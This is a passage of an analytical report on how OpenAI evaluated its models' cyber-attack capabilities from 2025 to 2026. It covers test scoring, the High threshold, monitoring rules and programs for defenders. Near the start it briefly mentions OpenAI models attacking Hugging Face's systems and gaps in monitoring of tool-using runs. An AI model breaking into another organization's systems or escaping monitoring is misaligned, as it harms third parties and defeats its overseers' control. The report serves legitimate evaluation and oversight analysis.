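Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation into the hack. His office doesn't appear to have announced any finding on the February allegation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the July incident fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. By August OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor for serious incidents, including those in which a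 model could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

OpenAI has meanwhile tightened its internal safeguards. In August, it acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools. It began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false.

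For its next model, Astra, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes alignment tests and close monitoring as the company's general approach to internal deployment. These measures are much closer to what the Midas Project had asked for than the monitoring OpenAI had in February. The August monitoring rule also depends on a model's overall capability, not on a finding of long-range autonomy. OpenAI plans to bring the new safeguards together in its revised Preparedness Framework.

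### California and European law

Three months after the Midas Project's allegation, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI designates this document, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It is also the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the models in the EU, and its board oversees the risks there.

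The new document applies to models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on how much computing power a developer used. OpenAI can apply the Preparedness Framework to a model of any size. The release rules are similar. The new document bars OpenAI from releasing a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" until it adds enough safeguards. The document refers readers to an appendix of version 2 for more detail on how OpenAI makes release decisions.

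The legal document also commits OpenAI to some deadlines that are not in version 2. OpenAI must publish material changes to the document, and its reasons for them, within 30 days. For models covered by EU law, it must consider every six months whether the risk reports on the most capable ones need updating. Under the 30-day rule, a change to the document's meaning would belong in a public change log, whereas in February OpenAI explained its reading of version 2 in a note near the end of a system card.

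However, the legal document doesn't repeat the duty to have misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. It covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. Its levels for loss of control, the category that includes misaligned models, are still "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement. If the Midas Project made the same allegation about a new model, OpenAI could reply that the internal-deployment duty is in a voluntary policy, not in the framework that California requires it to follow. The group could answer that OpenAI says the two documents describe its practices "together", so the law's ban on misleading statements might cover both.

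## How was High tested in 2025, and why was no model rated High that year?

OpenAI tested its 2025 models by giving them practice systems to break into, and it rated them all below High in cybersecurity. Through the summer, the models made little progress without help in the most realistic test, a set of emulated networks called Cyber Range. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released in November, broke into most of the networks. OpenAI kept it below High mainly because it wasn't consistent enough on CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real flaws in web applications that OpenAI had just added to its tests.

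The capture-the-flag scores below are for professional challenges, with up to twelve attempts at each. The scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max come from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*.

| Model (2025) | Capture-the-flag | Cyber Range scenarios solved unaided | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April | 59%, on the old challenges | 0 of 2 | Not used |
| o4-mini, April | 41%, on the old challenges | 0 of 2 | Not used |
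| ChatGPT agent, July | Slightly below o3, on new and harder challenges | 0 of 2 | Not used |
| gpt-oss-120b after training to attack, August | Below o3 | 0 of 5 | Not used |
| GPT-5, August | 27% | 0 of 5 | Not used |
| GPT-5-Codex, September | Well above GPT-5 | 2 of 4 | Not used |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November | 76% | 6 of 8, later 9 of 11 | Well above earlier models |
| GPT-5.2, December | Strong, but below the threshold | 7 of 11 | 11 points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
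| GPT-5.2-Codex, December | Highest of the year | 8 of 11 | Slightly above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |

### Two small networks

In April, OpenAI introduced Cyber Range, an emulated network with two scenarios, with o3 and o4-mini. The company had promised this network when it rated deep research Medium.

The larger scenario imitated the network of a small online shop. The model started with control of one machine and had to find the weak points itself to reach sensitive data in the shop's cloud storage. Every step used a familiar kind of attack, so the hard part was exploring the network, putting the steps in the right order and making them work on real software. The smaller scenario had only two machines. OpenAI conceded that it lacked realism, but included it because a model too weak to solve the larger scenario might still solve the smaller one.

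OpenAI tested the models with the goal alone, with a rough plan, and with partly written code for the solution. Neither o3 nor o4-mini solved either scenario with the goal alone or with the plan, but both usually succeeded with the code. OpenAI said it placed the models below High because they failed the scenarios without the code and hadn't done well enough on the professional capture-the-flag challenges.

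The Cyber Range result is good evidence against a High rating on one of the two criteria, automating complete operations against reasonably hardened targets. A model that can't get through a small shop's network even when given a plan is nowhere near doing that. The result is weaker evidence about the other criterion, finding and exploiting relevant vulnerabilities, because a model could be good at that and still fail to get through a network. OpenAI had only the capture-the-flag score for that criterion, and 59% is not obviously low.

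Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, ran separate tests. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Irregular concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

### Harder challenges and flat results

In July, OpenAI rebuilt its capture-the-flag set for ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks with a browser and other software. It added challenges from more recent competitions and removed trivial ones. Models scored "roughly 30–50% lower" on the new set. If that means a proportional fall, o3's 59% would have been between 30% and 41%. The drop from o3's score in April to GPT-5's 27% in August therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's models had become much worse at hacking.

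OpenAI reran o3 and o4-mini on the new challenges, and ChatGPT agent did about as well as they did. ChatGPT agent failed both Cyber Range scenarios unless it had the partly written code.

For GPT-5 in August, OpenAI expanded Cyber Range to five scenarios. The main version, gpt-5-thinking, solved none of them unaided. A smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, solved the two-machine scenario twice in thirty attempts, and with hints it became the first model to complete the online shop scenario. OpenAI said this was likely because the larger model typically stopped sooner. If so, the larger model's score of zero partly reflected how long it kept working, and an attacker can tell a model to continue.

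Irregular found that GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* says the model could reason and act in sophisticated ways "but not reliably". GPT-5 sometimes identified the right approach but dismissed it as unlikely to work instead of trying it.

GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, followed in September. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) reports "significant improvement" on both tests but gives no scores. It also reports that the Safety Advisory Group found the model to be below High. OpenAI published GPT-5-Codex's Cyber Range results two months later, in the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

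### Training an open model to attack

In August OpenAI also released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. OpenAI confirmed that the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach the indicative thresholds for High as released. But an attacker could train it further, so OpenAI's researchers tried that themselves before the release.

For the experiment, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used reinforcement learning to train the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, gave it a command line and a web browser, and blocked sites where it could find solutions. They kept the professional challenges for the final test. The experiment partly addressed Stein-Perlman's earlier complaint about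 the lack of such training, though for a weaker model than o3.

The training made little difference. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No version of gpt-oss solved a Cyber Range scenario without hints. The researchers tried three other ways to improve the model's performance, and none added more than four percentage points.

The same approach had worked better in biology, mostly because it removed the model's refusals and improved its use of the browser. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss had never refused the test questions, and browsing helped it make progress on a challenge only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from misjudging time limits, guessing at answers and giving up on promising approaches too soon, which have little to do with hacking. A model's cybersecurity scores could therefore jump without any special training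 in attacks, because the model had become better at long tasks.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged they might have missed some of the model's ability. Their training set was fairly small and contained no real-world zero-days, and the software they put around the model was simple. METR (2025) reviewed the method and sent 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and the SAG. OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days, which would have excluded, for instance, a long trial with human attackers.

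### Three skills and three tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published on 18 November, has the company's fullest account that year of how it turned the definition of High into tests. OpenAI had studied past cybersecurity incidents that caused severe harm by either of the two routes to High. It found that each one had demanded three skills:

- discovering advanced exploits that are useful in real operations
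- automating a complete attack toward a goal
- working consistently enough to do more damage or avoid discovery

OpenAI didn't name the incidents, so nobody outside the company can check the finding. The finding also comes from attacks in which people had to supply the skills their tools lacked. Even if every past attack needed all three skills, a model with only one could still be dangerous if its users had the other two.

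OpenAI associated the three skills with three tests. The natural pairing is capture-the-flag with exploits, Cyber Range with complete attacks, and CVE-Bench with consistency. However, OpenAI's table puts the first two tests under one heading, "Vulnerability Identification & Exploitation".

OpenAI now used only professional challenges in the capture-the-flag test because its models had become too good at the easier ones. It kept the twelve-attempt score and again cautioned that such challenges leave out most of the work of a real campaign, such as deceiving people and blending in with normal activity.

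Cyber Range had eight scored scenarios in November, four of them new. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in sixteen trials. OpenAI considered this test much more realistic than capture-the-flag, but the test networks had no defenders or monitoring that could interrupt an attack. They also lacked the clutter that builds up over years of use, which made the best attack path easier to find.

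CVE-Bench has 40 challenges based on publicly recorded flaws in free, open-source web applications. OpenAI used only 34 of them because of technical problems. The model received a general goal but no description of the flaw, and had to probe the application from outside, without seeing its code. OpenAI scored single attempts. It considered the benchmark a limited measure of overall risk because flaws in web applications matter less in real operations than flaws in operating systems.

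OpenAI concluded that excelling on all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because High requires success against reasonably hardened targets and OpenAI acknowledged that its practice networks were not yet hardened. The tests could therefore help rule out High, but not establish that a model had reached it. Once a model did well on all three, OpenAI would have to decide without a conclusive test, which is roughly what happened in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence that it was.

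It is harder to see why the November scheme required all three skills. A model that reliably found and exploited flaws in operating systems but was poor at probing websites would do badly on CVE-Bench and so, by OpenAI's rule, could not be High. Yet under version 2 a model can reach High by either of two routes, and automating the discovery and exploitation of relevant vulnerabilities is one of them. The SAG could still have rated such a model High, because version 2 lets it consider evidence beyond the tests.

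### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Cyber Range allowed sixteen attempts, which raised scores even more than the twelve-attempt rule did. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, chance of succeeding at least once. Its single-attempt score would stay at about 5% however many times OpenAI repeated the measurement.

On Cyber Range, a model with that success rate would pass slightly more than half the scenarios. A model that succeeded on one attempt in five would pass about 97% of them, and OpenAI would record the same "PASS" as for a model that never failed.

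ChatGPT agent's results show how much luck affects these tests. It failed the two-machine scenario in all sixteen trials in July, but succeeded once when OpenAI ran thirty trials in August. If its true success rate was one in thirty, it had a 58% chance of failing every trial in July. Scoring over twelve attempts also turns August's success rate of about 3% into a score of 40%, because twelve trials picked at random from the thirty have a 40% chance of including the successful one.

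The capture-the-flag score may be slightly higher than a true twelve-attempt result. OpenAI wrote that it recorded the score "over the best set of rollouts" from sixteen, but didn't explain how it chose the set. If it took the best twelve attempts, a success in any of the sixteen would count, and the model with a 5% chance on each attempt would score 56% instead of 46%.

CVE-Bench was the only one of the three tests that OpenAI scored on single attempts, so it was the only one that could measure consistency. Given sixteen attempts at each of the 34 challenges, a model with a 5% chance of success on every attempt would score about 56%, and so would a model that always solves the same 19 challenges and never solves the others. On single attempts, the first model would score about 5% and the second would still score about 56%.

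Criminals could do a lot with model H by looking for companies with the flaws it handles well. Model G would need twenty attempts on average for each success, and every failure on a live network would give the defenders a chance to notice. OpenAI gave similar reasons for using single attempts. It wanted to know how cheaply a model could find flaws and whether it could avoid detection by systems that watch for repeated attempts. Its experts also considered the CVE-Bench flaws relatively straightforward, so a model that often missed them was unlikely to be dependable on harder ones.

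But consistency matters much less when the attacker can practice in private. Someone looking for a flaw in a popular program can run their own copy, fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing, and then use one working exploit against thousands of victims. Wallace and colleagues had already drawn this distinction in August. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They wrote that well-resourced attackers might manage that many while searching open-source code, but that it would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system. A consistency requirement therefore suits complete operations better than vulnerability discovery.

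### The ruling on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed six of the eight Cyber Range scenarios, including the two that o3 had failed in April. It got partial credit for a seventh, where it exploited an accidental misconfiguration, and failed the most sophisticated one. A main reason for keeping o3 below High had been that it could not get through a practice network, and that reason did not apply to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

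OpenAI attributed much of the improvement to "compaction", which lets a model continue a task beyond a single context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. Hacking tasks often fill one window with long records of commands and results, so OpenAI allowed up to ten windows. The model's scores rose largely because it was better at long tasks, as the experiment with gpt-oss had suggested.

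OpenAI judged that the model was below its thresholds for potentially High capability on both capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench. In explaining the rating, it singled out CVE-Bench and wrote that "a consistent pattern of mistakes, even occasional ones" was incompatible with large-scale attacks. That standard is very demanding if OpenAI meant it literally, because human criminals often make mistakes and still do great damage, and the test in version 2 of the framework is only whether a model removes the bottlenecks that hold them back.

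GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did less well in Irregular's tests than in OpenAI's. It succeeded in 37% of attempts at simulated network attacks, 41% at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 43% at evading detection. It solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones. GPT-5 had solved 17, 11 and 1 respectively, so Irregular judged the new model to be similarly capable or slightly less so. Irregular concluded that the model would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and saw no sign that the model could meet either criterion for High.

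The capture-the-flag score almost tripled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but surprisingly, Irregular found no progress. The most likely explanation is that Irregular did not make full use of compaction, which needs extra software that Irregular had little time to experiment with. If so, it tested the model without the full benefit of its main new advantage. An attacker could have spent longer getting compaction to work, so these results were weak support for a rating below High.

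The SAG reviewed all the evidence and found that the model did not meet the criteria for High, though it was meaningfully better at cybersecurity than its predecessors. It advised OpenAI's leadership to make the tests harder, invest in safeguards faster and keep making sure outside testers got the most out of the models. It also recommended exploring whether to consider "other avenues for evaluating potential cyber harm than the two currently described" in the framework.

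This last recommendation suggests that by November OpenAI was treating the two routes in version 2 as a complete list rather than as examples. If they were only examples, the SAG could already have considered other kinds of harm when it rated a model. OpenAI also restated the definition in the card as "including either by", with the same extra word that Mowshowitz had used in his summary.

### The December models

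OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, in December and found no "plausible chance" that it would reach High. GPT-5.2 scored 11 percentage points lower than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on CVE-Bench, or about four of the 34 challenges. OpenAI still described the two models as similarly capable.

The GPT-5.2 card also describes High more concretely. A model would qualify if it could develop working zero-day exploits that operate remotely against well-defended systems, or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. This sounds like a lower bar than version 2's, because a model can assist an attacker without automating anything. But the model worked alone in all three tests, so none of them measured how much it could assist a person.

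OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published one week later on 18 December, covers GPT-5.2-Codex. This model had the highest capture-the-flag score so far and a slightly better CVE-Bench score than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The SAG and OpenAI's leadership determined that it, too, lacked the consistency needed for High.

On Cyber Range, which now had eleven scenarios, GPT-5.2-Codex passed 72.7%, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 63.6% for GPT-5.2. These gaps mean little, because each scenario is worth about nine percentage points and a model with a 5% chance of solving a scenario on each attempt has about a 50% chance of passing it. GPT-5.2-Codex beat GPT-5.2 by a single scenario, which it solved by a path OpenAI hadn't intended. OpenAI recorded a full pass, although it had given GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only partial credit for using an unintended path in an earlier version of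 the same scenario. The full pass seems fairer, since a real intruder could use any path that worked.

Irregular's scores were much higher by then:

| Model | Vulnerability discovery and exploitation | Network attacks | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April | 29% | 29% | 51% |
| GPT-5, August | 35% | 49% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November | 41% | 37% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2, December | 83% | 100% | 73% |
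| GPT-5.2-Codex, December, medium and hard challenges only | 80% | 79% | 49% |

The sudden rise probably reflects a change in the test as well as better models. Irregular gave GPT-5 up to 50 turns per challenge in August and the December models up to 1,000, so the earlier scores may have understated what the models could do with more turns. It also changed the set of challenges during the year.

GPT-5.2-Codex was also cheap to use, at an average of $5.90 per success on the vulnerability challenges, including failed runs. Money would therefore not have limited an attacker much if they needed that kind of work. However, Irregular also tested the model on CyScenarioBench, and it solved none of the challenges, which required it to plan and carry out attacks in several stages and recover when something went wrong.

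GPT-5.2-Codex's failure on CyScenarioBench is good evidence that it could not automate complete operations, and it supports OpenAI's rating better than a shortfall on relatively easy web flaws does. The rating is less well supported on the other route to High, which is finding and exploiting flaws in real, well-maintained software. An 80% success rate on medium and hard vulnerability challenges doesn't prove that a model can do this, but OpenAI had no published test showing that GPT-5.2-Codex couldn't.

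### Thresholds without numbers

OpenAI wrote in several of its 2025 system cards that it compared capture-the-flag scores with "the thresholds established by the Preparedness Framework". Version 2 of the framework contains no threshold scores, and OpenAI didn't give any for cybersecurity in that year's cards.

OpenAI was more open about biology. Its card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave an indicative threshold of 36.4% for a test on fixing errors in laboratory procedures, which was the 80th-percentile score among a group of scientists with PhDs. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI had no comparable human score for its cybersecurity tests, though they expected that a professional could solve every Cyber Range scenario and most of the capture-the-flag challenges.

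GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on the capture-the-flag evaluation and fell short of the threshold, so the threshold in November was above 76%. GPT-5.2-Codex may have crossed it in December. OpenAI had said that the capture-the-flag results of both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 were below the threshold, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it said this only about the CVE-Bench result.

Wallace and colleagues came closest to publishing a number for the High threshold. They calculated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to reach 75% on capture-the-flag challenges, to find out whether repeated attempts alone could bring it to High levels. This suggests 75% was the threshold, although a caption in the same paper refers to "our 50% professional human level performance". If 75% was the threshold in August, OpenAI either raised it by November or was using different challenges.

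In April, models were below High because they couldn't get through two practice networks and didn't solve enough challenges. By November, a model could get through both networks, but it was not rated High, mainly because it was inconsistent. OpenAI measured consistency with a test it introduced in the same document as the result. Without published numbers, outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI was improving its tests or changing the criteria so that models stayed below High.

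OpenAI has a reasonable defense. High is about scaling up attacks, which is difficult with an unreliable tool. Irregular had pointed out GPT-5's unreliability in August, before OpenAI made consistency a formal requirement. The older tests had also become too easy. But the defense would be much more convincing if OpenAI had stated in November, before testing the two December models, what CVE-Bench score would count as consistent.

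## What did OpenAI predict in late 2025 about its upcoming models?

In November 2025, OpenAI predicted that models would cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". In December, it said it was preparing as though any new model might be High, and eight days later it repeated the November forecast. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, wrote in January 2026 that the company would reach the level "soon". Thirteen days later, OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time.

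| Date | Where | Wording | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | System card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI expects "models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future" | Forecast |
| 10 December 2025 | Company post on cyber resilience | "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" | Planning assumption |
| 18 December 2025 | System card for GPT-5.2-Codex | Same sentence as in November | Forecast |
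| 23 January 2026 | Altman on X | "We are going to reach the Cybersecurity High level on our preparedness framework soon" | Forecast |
| 5 February 2026 | System card for GPT-5.3-Codex | "the first launch we are treating as High capability" | Designation |

Altman's post also announced a month of launches for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* took this to mean that the new Codex releases would bring the company to the High level. That proved right, although Altman didn't tie the level to a particular launch in the passage that VOI's *OpenAI Prepares a Series of Codex Updates and Cyber Security Reinforcement* (2026) reproduces.

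### Forecasts, plans and designations

OpenAI's forecast was hard to disprove because the company gave no date or probability and didn't indicate which model it had in mind. If the first High model had arrived in late 2026, "the near future" would still have been defensible.

The statement of 10 December describes how OpenAI would act rather than predicting what its models would do. Even if the company thought each new model had only a one-in-ten chance of being High, it would be sensible to prepare for that rating, because safeguards take time to build, but not to predict it for the next model. A lower rating therefore wouldn't prove the plan wrong, and OpenAI's finding that same month that GPT-5.2 had no "plausible chance" of reaching High didn't contradict the post. In the post, OpenAI forecast only that upcoming models would "continue on this trajectory" of rising capability, not when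 they would reach the threshold.

A designation applies to a specific existing model and triggers the duties in version 2 of the framework. OpenAI published no such designation before February.

The planning assumption still had some practical effect. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) dates the company's cyber-specific safety training to GPT-5.2, a model below High. OpenAI trained GPT-5.2-Codex to refuse operational help with malware, stolen passwords and multi-step exploits. It reported a small drop in helpfulness on risky requests that could serve either attack or defense, so safeguards that the framework did not yet require made the model slightly less useful to security engineers. By April 2026, OpenAI had made the approach a general principle, writing that "safeguards cannot wait for a single future threshold". It reasoned that people kept getting stronger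 results out of existing models by building better software around them and spending more on computing.

### A different description of High

In the December post, OpenAI explained what it meant by High without quoting version 2. The two descriptions don't match.

| | Version 2, April 2025 | Post of 10 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | Automates discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities | Develops working zero-day remote exploits |
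| Target of the exploits | Not specified | "Well-defended systems" |
| Operations | Automates complete operations | Can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions |
| Target of the operations | "Reasonably hardened" | Companies or industrial sites |
| Scale | The model must remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Not mentioned |

The post's description of exploits is stricter than version 2's. It requires a zero-day, whereas an "operationally relevant" vulnerability could be an old one that many firms have failed to patch. The exploit must also be remote, working over a network without earlier access to the machine, and it must succeed against a well-defended system. A model that broke into thousands of small firms through a known bug in their remote-access software would probably count as High under version 2, but it would not meet this part of the post's description.

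The part about operations is mostly looser, because the model only has to assist. An expert intruder might run the whole attack and ask the model which of 400 stolen accounts would attract the least attention. The model would have automated very little, but its help could easily determine whether the theft succeeded or set off an alarm. OpenAI didn't define "meaningfully", and a broad reading comes close to the beta's Medium level, which covered models that sped up an attacker's work. However, the post requires the operation to be complex, stealthy and "aimed at real-world effects", which would exclude a quick, noisy raid on a careless company.

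The choice of description can change how three of the imaginary models are rated. Model D, which uses leaked passwords to hold ordinary companies to ransom, is clearly High under version 2. It might not be High under the December description, because it never writes an exploit and a rater could easily decide that its attacks are neither complex nor stealthy. Model E needs three months and $5 million to produce one exploit for a fully updated phone. It was borderline under version 2 because it might not remove any bottleneck, but the December description has no such condition, so model E is High. Model F, which helps many people carry out attacks they couldn't manage alone, very probably becomes High too.

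OpenAI also made industrial intrusions more central to the definition. In version 2, attacks on industrial systems appear only among the reasons for the Critical threshold.

OpenAI didn't explain the new wording. It may have come from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which, according to OpenAI's November card, had recommended exploring ways of evaluating cyber harm other than version 2's two routes. Evaluating help for a human attacker would be an obvious alternative. But OpenAI didn't link the new wording to that recommendation, and it returned to version 2's text in the GPT-5.2-Codex card on 18 December. Version 2 is the actual policy, so its wording should decide a disputed case, but someone who had read only the post would have had a different idea of what OpenAI was preparing for.

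### The rise from 27% to 76%

The only measurements in the December post are capture-the-flag scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI did not mention in the post that both scores are for professional challenges, or that a model got credit for a challenge if it succeeded within twelve attempts.

Because each model had twelve attempts at each challenge, the scores in the post don't measure reliability, which was the main thing OpenAI thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lacked. If all the challenges were equally difficult, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score of 76% would mean that it succeeded on only about 11% of single attempts. If it always solved some challenges and never solved the others, its single-attempt rate would be 76%. The equivalent range for GPT-5 is about 2.6% to 27%.

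Measuring the rise from GPT-5 also made it look steeper. In the GPT-5 system card in August, OpenAI reported that o3, released in April, still had the highest score on professional challenges, and that GPT-5 did not appear to improve on earlier models. Measured from o3, the rise would have been smaller and taken seven months instead of three.

Much of the improvement came from compaction, which gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a longer working memory. OpenAI didn't publish a score without it, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 49 percentage points came from compaction.

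Outside testers saw much less progress, though most of them weren't testing hacking. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. Its estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours and 15 minutes, and both estimates were highly uncertain. METR didn't find that the new model did significantly better with software that let it use several context windows. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model did slightly better overall with the feature on, but worse in some settings.

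Irregular tested hacking ability and found no progress since GPT-5, but it didn't make full use of compaction. Its result fits the idea that compaction produced most of OpenAI's gain, but can't confirm that idea because Irregular used its own challenges.

The gain was still real, since customers got the longer working memory along with the model and an attacker could use it too. But the two scores are weak evidence of how later models would perform. A new training technique can cause a jump that later models don't repeat, and a score of 76% can't rise another 49 points. OpenAI had better evidence for its forecast in the Cyber Range results, but it didn't mention them in the post.

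Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the models' ability to work for extended periods was the "forcing function" for the warning. He said this ability made brute-force attacks possible, but that any defended environment would catch them "pretty easily".

Matin's comment is reassuring about attacks on a live network, but less so about the search for new flaws, which an attacker can do in private. It also doesn't fit well with the post's description of High. If the recent progress was mostly in attacks that defenders would catch, it brought the models closer to finding zero-days than to helping with stealthy intrusions.

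### Press and practitioner reactions

Axios, which reported the story first, wrote that upcoming models were "likely" to pose a high risk. OpenAI's post didn't use that word, but it was a fair summary of what the company had predicted in November, so Axios may have described OpenAI's view accurately but the post inaccurately. Axios also quoted the planning sentence and noted that OpenAI had given no date for the first High model.

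Babu wrote for Reuters that the models "could pose" a high risk. This is closer to OpenAI's original statement, but it still turns a statement about the company's preparations into a warning about the models. Bloomberg kept the distinction in its headline, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*.

All three headlines replaced "capability" with "risk". A model with High capability might add little risk if it has excellent safeguards, but readers could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI was about to release something it considered highly dangerous.

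Some outlets strayed further from what OpenAI had said. Techzine's *OpenAI warns of cyber risks posed by new AI models* said the next models "appear increasingly capable" of developing working zero-day exploits, which OpenAI had mentioned only in its description of High. Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) changed "well-defended systems" to "even the best-defended systems". Later in December, Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness and acknowledged that AI agents could uncover critical vulnerabilities. Windows Central's *OpenAI's CEO just admitted his new AI agents have a serious security problem* made this sound like a flaw in the agents.

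People in the security business took the warning calmly. Security Boulevard wrote that it should surprise "exactly no one". Jon Abbott, chief executive of the security company ThreatAware, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* that the best defense would still be "nailing the fundamentals first". He worried most about old kinds of attack carried out with AI's scale and precision.

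Abbott's advice suits the danger in version 2, a large volume of familiar attacks, because firms that install updates and check their accounts would stop many of them. It protects less fully against zero-days, for which no update exists, though good basic security can still limit how far an intruder gets. Abbott also said that models able to develop zero-day exploits had already "dramatically lowered" the barrier for criminals. OpenAI had not reported that any of its models could develop such exploits.

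### What OpenAI promised defenders

OpenAI announced four initiatives in the December post. Two became substantial programs within a few months, but there is much less public information about the other two.

OpenAI planned to give people working on cyberdefense tiered access to more capable versions of its models. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the pilot, which launched the day the company released GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to avoid some safeguards that hinder legitimate work, and an invitation-only group could ask for more permissive models. OpenAI also committed $10 million in usage credits, aimed at teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

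By April 2026, OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members of the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can analyze compiled software without its source code. OpenAI warned that it might restrict such models for customers whose use it couldn't see, including those whose data it had agreed not to keep. Monitoring is needed to detect an engineer who passes the identity check and later attacks other people's systems.

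OpenAI's *Security* news page lists several expansions of the effort in August and September under the name Daybreak. In September, *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was expected to announce wider access for critical infrastructure.

**Aardvark** was an AI agent for finding and fixing flaws in code. OpenAI was testing it privately in December, and it had already found previously unrecorded flaws in open-source software. It became Codex Security on 6 March 2026, according to a note added to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026) explains that the tool examines a company's code, tests suspected flaws in a sealed environment, writes exploits to confirm them, and proposes repairs. OpenAI said at the launch that false alarms had fallen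 by more than half.

In April, OpenAI credited Codex Security with contributing to more than 3,000 fixes for serious vulnerabilities. It had also provided free scanning to over 1,000 open-source projects, as OpenAI had promised in its December post. The tool does much of what version 2 describes as a route to High, which is finding and exploiting flaws automatically, but it does so at the request of the code's owner.

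OpenAI said it would create a Frontier Risk Council of experienced defenders to advise it on the line between useful capability and potential misuse, starting with cybersecurity. It said their advice would directly inform its tests and safeguards. It promised more details "soon", but it doesn't appear to have announced the council's members or published any of its advice since. The council may have met privately, in which case outsiders can't know whether it influenced later decisions.

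**Joint threat modeling.** OpenAI expected that attackers could misuse any company's frontier model, so it was working with rivals through the Frontier Model Forum on a shared account of how attackers might do so. The Forum's 2026 report on cyber thresholds is the closest published result, though it deals more with how companies write their frameworks than with particular attacks. In August 2026, more than a hundred organizations signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had attacked the month before. The letter calls for a global effort to strengthen defenses, which is broader and easier to agree on than a threat model.

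### The biology precedent

OpenAI had issued a similar but firmer warning about biology six months earlier. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, the company wrote that it expected that upcoming models "will reach" High. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Axios that these would be "some of the successors" of o3 (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025).

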